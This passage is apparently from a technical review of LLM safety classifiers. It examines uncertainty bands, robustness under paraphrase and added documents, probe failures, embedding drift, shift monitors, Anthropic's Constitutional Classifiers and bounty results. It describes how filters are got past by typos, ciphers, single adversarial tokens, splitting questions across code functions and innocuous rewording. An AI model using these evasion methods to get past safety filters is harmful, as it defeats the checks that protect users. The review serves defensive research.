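How a filter handles uncertain texts matters as much as how it picks them. *BanglaVeilGuard* (Hassan and Hossain, 2026) describes a filter for Bangla prompts that refuses when the probability of "unsafe" is at least 0.43. Otherwise, it sends the prompt to review if no label has a probability above 0.55. In the tests, nobody reviewed these prompts, and the user got a refusal or a request for clarification instead of an answer. The filter cut the success rate of attacks on the chatbot Claude Opus 4.8 from 93.8% to 6.3%, but over-refusal rose from 2.2% to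 44.4%. The filter's separate false-positive rate was 20%, so the review rule probably caused about half of the over-refusals. A band defined by uncertainty most affects people whose way of writing is rare in the training data. For benign prompts in regional dialect, over-refusal reached 73.3%.

### Confident errors

A review band catches a mistake only if the classifier was unsure about that input. Hu measured this by removing the half of the texts on which each model was least confident, as if people had reviewed them. Gemma 2 9B's error rate on the remaining half was 8.4%, down from 17.3% on all texts. OLMo's was still 24.7%. Temperature scaling can't improve these figures because it doesn't change which texts a model is least confident about.

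Better-calibrated confidence scores can also be worse at detecting errors. When Hu asked the models to state their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, their answers were better calibrated than the probabilities computed from their logits, but the computed probabilities were better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. Hu also describes a system by Bachar and colleagues (2026) that learns from both signals when to call in a person.

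Attackers can aim for confident errors. If each edit can change the logit by at most 2, two edits may be enough to get a harmful text with a logit of 4 past a threshold of 0, but a band from −2 to 2 raises the minimum to three edits. Unlike softer confidence alone, the band therefore adds some protection, but an attacker who can keep testing new wordings may still find one that scores below −2.

The operator can look for such errors by reviewing a random sample of prompts the filter allowed, but this is slow when harm is rare. In the traffic example with a band from −2 to 2, only about one allowed prompt in 42,000 is harmful.

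## Tests under changed inputs and updated models

A classifier that passes its tests can fail later because the texts it receives change, or because someone updates the language model it depends on. Researchers have measured how much damage both kinds of change can do to real safety classifiers. None of their experiments varied a slope limit, so the results don't show how much one would help.

### Altered prompts and added documents

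Bassani and Sanchez, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested 15 guard models in *On Guardrail Models Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (2025). Some of their inputs disguised a harmful request with typos, camouflaged keywords, ciphers or veiled expressions. Others targeted the guard model itself, for example by exploiting its ability to follow instructions. Simple disguises got past most of the models, and a single adversarial token misled them 44.5% of the time on average.

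That average limits what any certificate could have guaranteed, because if adding one token flips a verdict, no valid proof can show that the verdict withstands every one-token change. But an operator may be able to strip out a token that ordinary users never type, so the figure is weaker evidence about ordinary wording. Paraphrases are a milder test, but Pinneri and Louizos found that they still flipped 36% to 75% of confident "unsafe" verdicts, depending on the model.

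Unfamiliar prompts can be as hard to classify as disguised ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that the best of ten guard models fell from 91.0% accuracy on public prompts to 33.8% on unseen ones.

A filter's verdict can also change when the request stays the same. Many chatbots look up relevant documents and add them to the user's prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether harmless documents affect a filter's verdict. The researchers added five Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful requests and compared the verdicts with and without the passages. Three of the filters were Llama Guard models, and two were general-purpose OpenAI models instructed to act as classifiers.

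The passages changed 10.9% of the input filters' verdicts on average, from 3% for the most stable model to 24% for Llama Guard 4. About 72% of these changes replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one, and the share of harmful requests missed rose by about 7 percentage points. When the same models judged chatbots' answers, 8.4% of verdicts changed. The researchers checked 150 of those changes by hand and found that 64% made the verdict worse.

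They repeated the test on 1,569 safe requests that resemble harmful ones. About 14% of the verdicts flipped, but only a third of these flips were errors. Encyclopedia text seems to push verdicts toward "safe", which makes the classifier miss harmful requests in the first set and corrects false alarms in this one.

Roughly 30% of the flips in both sets went from "safe" to "unsafe", which a uniform push toward "safe" could not cause. The operator therefore can't cancel the whole effect by lowering the threshold whenever a prompt contains documents.

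One passage caused most of the flips, and further passages added few. Randomly chosen passages also caused flips, and for two of the five input filters they caused more than relevant passages did. Instructing the models to ignore the documents reduced flips for all five output filters, but for four of the five input filters it raised the share of flips that were errors.

A slope limit measured in character edits couldn't cover this case. Each passage is at least 1,000 characters long, so adding five takes more than 5,000 insertions, although the request hasn't changed. An operator can avoid these flips in an input filter by classifying the request without the documents. The documents then need a separate check, since an attacker could hide instructions in them.

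### Probes that learn phrasing

A probe's accuracy can also depend on features that have little to do with harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on language models' activations at the last token of a prompt. The benign training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The harmful ones came from a separate collection, which was BeaverTailsEval for the accuracies in the table.

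| Language model | Prompts like the training data | New benign prompts (Dolly) | New harmful prompts (HarmBench) | New harmful prompts (AdvBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.6% | 85.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100.0% | 79.2% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 99.6% | 87.6% | 21.0% | 36.2% |

The probes labelled most unfamiliar prompts benign, whether or not they were harmful. A misplaced threshold may explain part of this. If the new harmful prompts still scored higher than the new benign ones, lowering the threshold would recover some of the lost accuracy. But Wang and colleagues report only accuracy, so we can't tell whether the harmful prompts did score higher.

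The next experiment is harder to dismiss. GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each prompt with something innocent but kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A good probe would label these cleaned prompts benign. Finally, GPT-4o reworded the cleaned prompts to remove the original phrasing as well. These are the results for AdvBench.

| Language model | Accuracy, original prompts | Accuracy, cleaned prompts | Accuracy, cleaned and reworded |
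|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes flagged about three quarters of the benign prompts when the phrasing stayed the same. With a higher threshold, they would pass more of these prompts but miss even more of the unfamiliar harmful prompts in the first table.

A classifier that only counts words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on the original data, close to the probes. Logistic regression and a small neural network were 23% to 30% accurate on cleaned prompts from AdvBench, no better than the original probes. The probes had learned to rely on something other than harm, even though the language models could recognise it. The models were at least 96.5% accurate when Wang and colleagues asked them whether a prompt was safe.

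Wang and colleagues conclude that the problem is inherent to probing, but their evidence is equally consistent with a problem in their training data, where the harmful and benign prompts came from different collections and differed in style. They didn't train a probe on data in which phrasing doesn't predict the label, such as the matched pairs that HaloGuard's developers used.

A slope limit can make a probe more dependent on phrasing. Suppose a probe reads two activations. The first reflects phrasing and is +2 for harmful training prompts and −2 for benign ones. The second reflects what the user wants and is +0.5 for harmful prompts and −0.5 for benign ones. Among linear probes that give every training prompt a margin of at least 1, with the threshold at 0, the least steep has weights of about (0.47, 0.12), so it relies mostly on phrasing. A probe with weights (0, 2) ignores phrasing but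 is about four times as steep.

| Prompt | Activations | Logit, gentle probe | Logit, steep probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, usual phrasing | (2, 0.5) | 1.00 | 1 |
| Benign, usual phrasing | (−2, −0.5) | −1.00 | −1 |
| Benign, phrased like a harmful prompt | (2, −0.5) | 0.88 | −1 |
| Harmful, phrased like a benign prompt | (−2, 0.5) | −0.88 | 1 |

The gentle probe gets the last two prompts wrong. Its certified radius on the training prompts is larger than the steep probe's, 2.06 against 0.5, so a developer comparing certificates would choose the wrong probe. An L2 penalty favours phrasing here because phrasing separates the training prompts by a wider gap. Adding prompts like the last two to the training data fixes this, because the gentlest probe with a margin of 1 on all four prompts is the steep one.

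### What happens when the embeddings drift

A probe may also fail on familiar prompts if the language model beneath it changes, since the same text then produces different activations. Sahoo and colleagues studied this in 2026 with a toxicity classifier. They trained an L2-regularised logistic regression on the embeddings of online comments, altered the embeddings of the test comments, and ran the old classifier on them. They report that a drift of 2%, or about one degree, reduced the AUC from about 85% to 50%. (An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing.)

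The paper simulates updates to a language model in three ways instead of actually updating one. The formulas in its appendix imply that these three methods produce changes of very different sizes at the same nominal drift of 0.02.

| Simulated drift | Length of the change | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise, different for each text | about 0.6 | about 31° |
| A shift in one fixed direction, the same for all texts | 0.02 | about 1.1° |
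| A partial rotation, the same for all texts | about 0.03 | about 1.8° |

The random noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 in each coordinate, and a typical embedding coordinate is only about 0.033 in size, so a substantial loss of accuracy would not be surprising.

The reported collapse is still too sudden for random noise on a linear score, which should lower the AUC gradually. According to the paper, drift below 0.01 reduces the AUC by less than 5%, while drift above 0.02 reduces the classifier to chance performance. If the logits of each class are normally distributed with the same spread, and noise of 0.01 lowers the AUC from 0.85 to 0.80, then noise of 0.02 should lower it to about 0.72.

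The paper's explanation has a similar problem. The paper calculates a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.79 at a drift of 0.02 and calls this the point where classification breaks down. In that calculation, the typical logit is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6, which would flip only about 5% of typical verdicts. The calculation omits a rescaling of the coordinates that could increase the effect of the noise, but as it stands it doesn't explain the collapse.

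The fixed shift is the clearest discrepancy. With a linear classifier, adding the same vector to every embedding adds the same number to every logit, so the order of the texts and the AUC stay the same. Rescaling each embedding to length 1 afterwards changes them very slightly. Yet Sahoo and colleagues report that all three kinds of drift reduced the AUC to between 46% and 52% at the largest magnitude. The formula for the fixed shift can't produce that result. One possible cause is an error in how the experiment prepared the drifted embeddings, which rerunning the code could confirm or rule out.

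Sahoo and colleagues also claim that instruction tuning makes a model harder to safeguard, but their tuned and untuned models differed in size. Wang and colleagues compared tuned and untuned versions of the same models, but tested them on new harmful prompts rather than drifted embeddings. Probes were 1 point more accurate on the tuned version for Gemma and 2 to 5 points less accurate for Qwen and Llama.

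The finding about confidence is more believable. When the simulated drift reduced accuracy to 52%, average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the errors had confidence above 0.8. Random noise moves logits in both directions without shrinking them, so a classifier can become much less accurate while its probabilities stay extreme. An operator who monitors only average confidence could easily miss the failure.

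The advice to retest a probe on labelled examples after every model update is also still sound, and it doesn't depend on the disputed numbers. How far embeddings move in a real update is still unknown, as Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge.

The experiment provides little evidence about slope limits, because it used one strength of L2 penalty throughout. Noise of length 0.6 could change the logit by up to 0.6‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the probe's slope. But noise in a random direction typically changes it by about 0.02‖w‖. A real update need not change the input in a random direction, so the worst case may matter more than this suggests.

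### Fine-tuning the guard model itself

A company may want to adapt a guard model's weights to its business. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 harmless examples from Alpaca. They then repeated the training with a penalty designed to preserve the models' ability to recognise harm. The table shows how often each model explicitly refused when given 20 harmful prompts.

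| Guard model | Original | After fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 85% | 0% | 75% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 20% |

The main result is Granite Guardian's fall from 85% to 0% after fine-tuning. Every output was then ambiguous, and Hossain and colleagues describe such output as incoherent. The model's activations for harmful and benign prompts had also become almost identical. It seems to have stopped working altogether, which is worse than losing only the ability to tell harmful prompts from benign ones but probably easier to notice before release.

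The refusal rate is a poor measure for models whose job is to label texts. Hossain and colleagues counted refusals by looking for keywords, and by that measure the original Llama Guard 3 refused only one of the 20 prompts. Llama Guard 3 usually answers "safe" or "unsafe", so the test may not have counted its correct verdicts. The sample is also so small that 15 refusals out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 53% to 89%. The refusal test contained no benign prompts, so the recovery to 75% could have come with more refusals of benign prompts.

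The penalty works as follows.

1. Before fine-tuning, the researchers record the model's activations on 80 harmful and benign prompts, some of them repeats.
2. They find 32 directions in each of several layers that capture the main differences among these activations, with extra emphasis on the difference between the harmful and benign averages.
3. During fine-tuning, they penalise any movement of the 80 prompts' activations along those directions, giving some directions more weight than others.
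4. They strengthen the penalty when it conflicts with the new task and relax it when the two agree.

Hossain and colleagues call the weights in the third step Fisher information, which normally measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to a parameter. Their formula instead uses the average squared activation along each direction, so it gives more weight to directions in which activations are large.

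A larger test of WildGuard used four sets of harmful prompts, and Llama Guard 3 judged the outputs. Fine-tuning raised the attack success rate from 9.2% to 17.1%, and the penalty reduced it to 3.6%. But WildGuard's refusal rate with the penalty was still lower than before fine-tuning, and 80% of its answers in the smaller test were ambiguous. An ambiguous answer may count as a failed attack even though it isn't a usable verdict.

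This penalty limits how far a change to the weights moves the activations for a fixed text, while a slope limit restricts how far the score moves when the text changes and the weights don't. A steep classifier therefore has a penalty of zero if its weights never change, and a classifier with a gentle slope can still score the same text very differently after an update.

An operator who expects both kinds of change has to allow for both. Write f for the logit before an update and g for the logit after it. If g has Lipschitz constant L, then for an old text x and an altered version y,

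|g(y) − f(x)| ≤ |g(x) − f(x)| + L · d(x, y).

If a harmful text originally had a margin of 4, the update moves its logit by at most 1, and L is 1 per edit, then the updated filter still blocks the text after any two edits. Without the update's effect, it would still block the text after any three. Measuring the first term, the change in the logit, takes one run of each model on x. The penalty helps keep this change small on the 80 prompts, but isn't guaranteed to do so on others.

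### Detecting a shift while the filter is running

An operator can also respond to changes in the inputs after they occur. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that needs no labels. It compares the classifier's last 100 or 200 scores with an equally large reference sample, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. This statistic is the largest difference, across all thresholds, between the shares of the two samples that fall below the same threshold. If 95% of the reference scores and 65% of the recent ones are below 0.5, the statistic is at least 0.30.

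Leong ran four classifiers on streams of 500 benign prompts followed by 300 shifted ones, with five kinds of shift. The monitor raises an alarm when the statistic exceeds a level rarely reached on 50 purely benign streams.

In 86.8% of 800 runs, the monitor raised an alarm after the shift began and raised none on a matching benign stream. Every shifted stream eventually set off the monitor, so the other runs failed because of false alarms. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. The delay was longest, at about 94 prompts, for Llama Guard 3 on prompts that mixed languages.

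The false-alarm rate was 2.0% to 9.5% per benign stream, depending on the classifier. If those rates held for a service with a million prompts a day, the monitor would raise 40 to 190 false alarms daily. Real traffic could cause more false alarms, since Leong found that a mix of several kinds of benign prompt made them 5.4 times as common unless the operator recalibrated the monitor on similar traffic.

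The short delay also depends on a very abrupt shift, since every prompt after the 500th was a shifted one. In a simulation with a constant share of shifted prompts, the monitor detected 80% of cases only when that share was at least about 20%. A cumulative-sum detector, which adds up small deviations over time, could detect a share of 4%, but took about 930 prompts. Both would probably miss a rise in harmful requests from 0.1% to 1% of traffic.

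An alarm doesn't mean that the classifier is making mistakes. Most of the shifted prompts were harmful, so even a perfect classifier would have set off the monitor by giving them high scores. A classifier that gave them the same low scores as benign prompts would not have set it off.

### Adapting the threshold with conformal prediction

After an alarm, Leong's system tries to adjust the classifier's decision rule with conformal prediction, a method for attaching error rates to a classifier's labels. For each text in a labelled calibration set, the basic version computes 1 minus the probability the classifier gave the correct label. It then finds a cut-off q that about 90% of these values don't exceed. For a new text, it keeps every label with a probability of at least 1 − q.

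Suppose q is 0.3, so a label needs a probability of at least 0.7. A text with a 0.9 probability of harm gets the single label "harmful". A text with a 0.6 probability of harm gets no label, and the system abstains. If q is 0.6, a label needs a probability of only 0.4, so a text with a 0.55 probability of harm keeps both labels, and the system again abstains.

The set of labels contains the correct one at least 90% of the time on average, provided the new texts are exchangeable with the calibration texts, meaning that their order carries no information. A shift breaks this assumption. The standard correction gives more weight to calibration texts that resemble the new texts. It works if the weights are accurate and the relation between a text and its correct label hasn't changed.

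Leong estimated the weights by training a logistic regression to tell old embeddings from new ones. The table shows coverage, the share of texts whose correct label was in the set, for two of the shifts. The target was 90%.

| Classifier | Before the shift | Public jailbreak prompts, without → with reweighting | Paraphrased harmful prompts, without → with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91.0% | 82.5% → 98.5% | 39.5% → 78.5% |
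| Text-Moderation | 88.0% | 79.0% → 81.0% | 36.5% → 37.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89.0% | 54.0% → 56.0% | 17.5% → 19.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 69.0% → 76.5% | 19.0% → 19.5% |

Reweighting did almost nothing for three of the four classifiers because all the calibration texts ended up with the same minimum weight. The regression had to separate 500 embeddings, and each Llama Guard embedding has 4,096 coordinates. A linear classifier can nearly always separate 500 points perfectly with that many coordinates, even if the two groups come from the same source. Every calibration text then looks completely unlike the new traffic and gets the minimum weight.

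Compressing the embeddings to 32 coordinates avoided the problem on the jailbreak prompts. Coverage rose to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 coordinates the weights became uniform again for both.

These figures don't show that the adapted filter was useful. Coverage counts a set with both labels as correct, so a system that keeps both labels for every text, sending everything to human reviewers, has 100% coverage. Leong didn't measure how often the system abstained. In addition, the calibration texts were all benign, while the shifted texts were all labelled harmful. Reweighting benign texts gives no direct evidence of how often the classifier misses harmful ones. Leong therefore presents the method as a heuristic without a guarantee, and tested the monitor and the adaptation separately.

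### Adapting later or bounding the score in advance

A slope limit applies from the first altered text, whereas a monitor needs many before it can detect a shift. If a filter misses 30% of the harmful prompts in a sudden shift and the monitor raises an alarm after 40 of them, about 12 have already got through. A single reworded prompt from an attacker barely changes the score distribution, so the monitor has nothing to detect.

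Adaptation can handle changes that are too large for a slope limit. A switch to another language, for instance, would usually move texts far beyond the average certified radius, where the theoretical bound on the error rate no longer helps. An operator with enough newly labelled texts can recalibrate or retrain the classifier for such traffic, however different it is from the old traffic. Without labels, the operator has to rely on assumptions like those behind the reweighting, which Leong's own test did not satisfy.

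A slope limit can also interfere with monitoring. If it makes scores change less under a shift, the monitor has a smaller change to detect. This is harmless if the filter's verdicts are still right, but if the filter gives a new kind of harmful text nearly the same low score as the benign texts around it, the monitor may never raise an alarm.

Updates to the language model are easier to handle because the operator knows when they will happen. Before switching, the operator can run the old and new versions on the same labelled texts, refit any probes and reset the thresholds to give the chosen false-positive rate. The comparison doesn't require a bound on the slope or a detector, and it can find a failure like Granite Guardian's before it affects users.

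## Evidence from deployed filters

Some AI companies publish how they built and tested the safety classifiers they run on live products. Anthropic has described its Constitutional Classifiers in two long papers, and neither describes limiting how sharply scores change from one input to another. The classifiers use something close to consistency training, and they smooth scores from one token to the next rather than across inputs.

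### Training data written from a list of rules

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is and isn't allowed. Their chemical-weapons constitution forbids help with producing certain agents but allows explanations of school chemistry. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category. The researchers then paraphrase these texts, translate them and wrap them in known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once.

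The training loss treats each rewrite separately and has no term comparing the scores of two versions. The effect should still be similar to consistency training, because if every version of a harmful request scores 0.99, the scores agree. The labels come from the constitution, not the classifier's own earlier scores, so training can't drift toward calling everything safe, as it did for some of Pinneri and Louizos's guard models. Adding more kinds of rewrite generally let the classifiers catch more attacks at a fixed false-positive rate. Some of the rewrites are jailbreak formats, so the gain may come from recognising those formats rather than from treating paraphrases alike.

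Training without the examples written from the list of harmless topics also made the classifiers much less robust at a fixed false-positive rate. These examples help put the boundary between harmful and benign inputs in the right place.

Sharma and colleagues name only one regulariser, a penalty for poor next-token prediction, which doesn't cap the slope. They say they left out some details for security reasons, so they may have used a slope limit without disclosing it.

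### Reading the whole exchange

The 2025 system had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get past it by splitting a harmful question across several functions in code and asking the model to reassemble it. Such a prompt may be hundreds of edits away from the same question asked directly, too far for a slope limit to help.

The proposed remedy, an "exchange classifier" that checks the prompt and answer together, should help here because the reassembled question often becomes recognisable once the model starts to reply. Disguising a question can also make the answers worse. Two attacks of this kind lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%, though other disguises may reduce accuracy less.

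Reading everything twice is expensive, so the later systems use a cascade, in which a cheap classifier screens all exchanges and passes only suspicious ones to a better classifier. In the production version, a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations passes on about 5.5% of traffic. For those exchanges the final logit is

0.55 × (probe's logit) + 0.45 × (larger classifier's logit).

If a rewording lowers the probe's logit by 4 but leaves the larger classifier's unchanged, the final logit falls by only 2.2. Combining the logits helps when the two classifiers make different mistakes, and on recorded attacks, the probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. But if the rewording lowers the probe's score below the threshold for passing on an exchange, the exchange never reaches the larger classifier.

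The probe also provides a little evidence on making a classifier's confidence less extreme. Cunningham and colleagues trained it on graded scores from a larger classifier and found that ordinary labels of 0 and 1 worked about as well.

### Smoothing from one token to the next

The probe computes a logit z at every token. During training, Cunningham and colleagues replace it with the average over the last 16 tokens:

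z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16.

In use, they keep a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

Suppose the threshold is 0 and every logit in a harmless answer is −3. One stray token with a logit of 20 raises the 16-token average to only −1.6, so the filter doesn't interrupt the answer. If the answer turns harmful and the logits jump to 5, the average passes 0 at the seventh harmful token. The drawback of smoothing is this delay, since the user may already have read the first six.

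Averaging logits across tokens does not guarantee that similar inputs get similar scores. Averaging dampens only changes that affect a few tokens, and changing one word of a prompt can affect every later token, because a language model's activations at each token depend on all the tokens before it. If the change lowers the logit at every later token by 6, the average of those logits also falls by 6. If such an edit exists, an attacker can use it to change the smoothed score substantially.

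The training loss even encourages the probe's score to rise steeply where an exchange turns harmful. The label describes the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly, and the probe shouldn't learn to flag the opening. The loss at each token therefore gets a weight proportional to e^z̄ₜ, where z̄ₜ is the averaged logit at that token. If the averaged logits at three tokens are −3, −3 and 4, the last token gets 99.8% of the weight, so training does very little to raise the scores of the harmless opening.

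On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people trying to extract weapons information, smoothing and weighting each reduced the number of attacks that got past the probes, and using both worked best. A smoothing window of around 16 tokens worked better than shorter or longer ones. This comparison isolates the effect of token smoothing, but nobody wrote the attacks to defeat these probes.

### What paid attackers found

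Anthropic also tests its filters by red-teaming, which means inviting people to attack them. The attackers mainly look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of forbidden questions.

Sharma and colleagues reported in January 2025 that an estimated 183 active participants had spent more than 3,000 hours trying to break a prototype guarded by classifiers. Nobody got it to answer all ten test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. An improved version refused only 0.38 percentage points more conversations than the unguarded model and required 23.7% more computation. In automated tests, it blocked 95% of attacks, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The human red-teaming result and the low refusal rate therefore come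 from different systems. The improved version also blocked 26% of the harmless questions in a set of very hard chemistry problems.

Willison (2025) objected that a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would also be worrying. Nine of the 113 reports got more than six answers at the half-detail standard. One successful tactic was to reword the question innocuously, for example by calling a toxin a "protein". Sharma and colleagues think such attacks mostly exploited lenient grading. That may be right, but a slope limit is meant to stop reworded questions from getting useful answers.

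Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later reported that a bug bounty had found one universal jailbreak against the first generation. Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems in their January 2026 paper. They call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The universal jailbreaks in the paper's table got such answers to all eight.

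| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Relative computing cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

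The count of zero universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade covers only the bounty programme. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The production system received an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming.

The production system has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per query, but the counts are too small to rank the systems with any confidence. If it were exactly as easy to break as the two-stage cascade, there would be a 48% chance of finding one vulnerability or none in 198,000 queries. Even at the rate for the separate classifiers, the chance would be about 12%. (Both calculations treat the older system's rate as exact and the discoveries as independent.)

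Several things also changed at once between the systems. The guarded model went from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, and the classifiers moved to newer base models. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and gave attackers sample questions with the grading criteria. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the guarded model matters little, but the results still don't isolate how much reading the whole exchange, the cascade, the probe or token smoothing contributed to any improvement. They also provide no evidence about a slope limit, because none of the four systems is reported to have one.

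The compute savings also have several causes. The two-stage cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but the updated second-stage classifier alone reduced compute threefold.

Comparisons of refusal rates need similar care. Anthropic describes the production system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. That rate is about a third lower than the 0.073% for the separate classifiers in the table, and the two systems in between had lower refusal rates than the production system. The 0.05% comes from running the system on real traffic between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026 without letting it block anything, while the other rates are from each system's first week in use.

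### What other developers disclose

Google's published work on filters focuses on distribution shift. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that probes for cyberattack requests generalised poorly from short inputs to long ones. New probe designs handled the longer inputs, but broad generalisation also required varied training data. The findings informed probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

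OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it combines the model's own refusals with safety classifiers and later detection of abuse, and that it added activation classifiers for GPT-5.6. This description doesn't show whether the company limits how sharply the classifiers separate harmful from benign inputs, trains them on paraphrases or calibrates their confidence. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones, but that result concerns the model's answers and isn't evidence about the sharpness of the filters.

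### Training the generator to avoid the boundary

Developers can also keep the classifier unchanged and change the answers it receives. In *Don't Walk the Line*, Ball and Haupt (2026) train the chat model to write answers that are easy for the filter to classify, a method they call Boundary Guidance. They tested it on openly available models, not on a company's live system.

Suppose the filter's score t is the true probability that an answer is harmful, and that passing a harmful answer and blocking a benign one each incur a loss of 1. The expected loss is t if the filter passes the answer and 1 − t if it blocks it. With a threshold of 0.5, the expected loss is 0.1 for an answer that scores 0.1 or 0.9, but 0.5 for one at the threshold. Ball and Haupt prove more generally that borderline answers are the least valuable if the threshold is set optimally and a higher score never makes passing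 an answer better or blocking it worse.

The training reward for each answer is

R = u + |t − 0.5|,

where u is a usefulness score from a separate reward model and t comes from the guard model Llama Guard 2 8B. An answer scoring 0.48 earns 0.02 from the last term, while one scoring 0.02 or 0.98 earns 0.48. The model can therefore earn the same bonus for a plainly harmful answer as for a plainly safe one, on the assumption that the filter will block the harmful one.

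Four chat models were trained on 7,880 ordinary, harmful and jailbreak prompts. GPT-4.1 then scored what the user would see after filtering, rating helpfulness from 1 to 4 and harmfulness from 0 to 3. Each cell gives helpfulness, then harmfulness.

| Chat model | Before training | Usefulness reward only | Both rewards | Boundary reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2.13, 0.27 | 2.38, 0.15 | 2.26, 0.17 | 1.40, 0.01 |
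| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.72, 0.19 | 2.76, 0.03 | 2.75, 0.04 | 2.75, 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.63, 0.07 | 2.65, 0.11 | 2.66, 0.04 | 2.67, 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.77, 0.14 | 2.79, 0.05 | 2.71, 0.03 | 2.80, 0.05 |

Training with both rewards made all four models less harmful, and helpfulness rose or stayed about the same. But the usefulness reward alone did about as well for the larger Qwen models and better for the smallest. Only Gemma clearly benefited from adding the boundary reward. The boundary reward alone also worked for the three larger models, but the smallest learned to refuse nearly everything.

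These differences are small, come from single training runs, and depend partly on the judge. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the models trained on the boundary reward alone, helpfulness rose only for the 14B model and fell for the other three.

The filter's quality also matters. With the boundary reward alone, Qwen2.5 7B became less harmful under two smaller classifiers but also less helpful. Helpfulness fell from 3.02 to 2.71 with a 125-million-parameter Granite classifier, and from 2.99 to 2.10 with ShieldGemma 2B. Ball and Haupt attribute the loss to classifiers with under one billion parameters, but size alone doesn't explain it, because the loss was larger with ShieldGemma, which has two billion.

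Another variant shows the risk of relying on the filter to catch what the model writes. It rewarded answers with higher harm scores whenever the prompt looked unsafe, so that the filter could block them more easily. The filter blocked far more answers but still missed some explicitly harmful ones. Harmfulness rose in three of the four models, and all four became less helpful.

Boundary Guidance increases the margins of typical answers without changing the classifier's slope. That can make ordinary verdicts more stable, but Ball and Haupt haven't proven a bound L on that slope, so they can't certify any radius. Their training also covers only the prompts they chose, and an attacker can look for other prompts that still produce borderline answers. A harmful answer that the filter wrongly scores at 0.02 would also receive nearly the full bonus.
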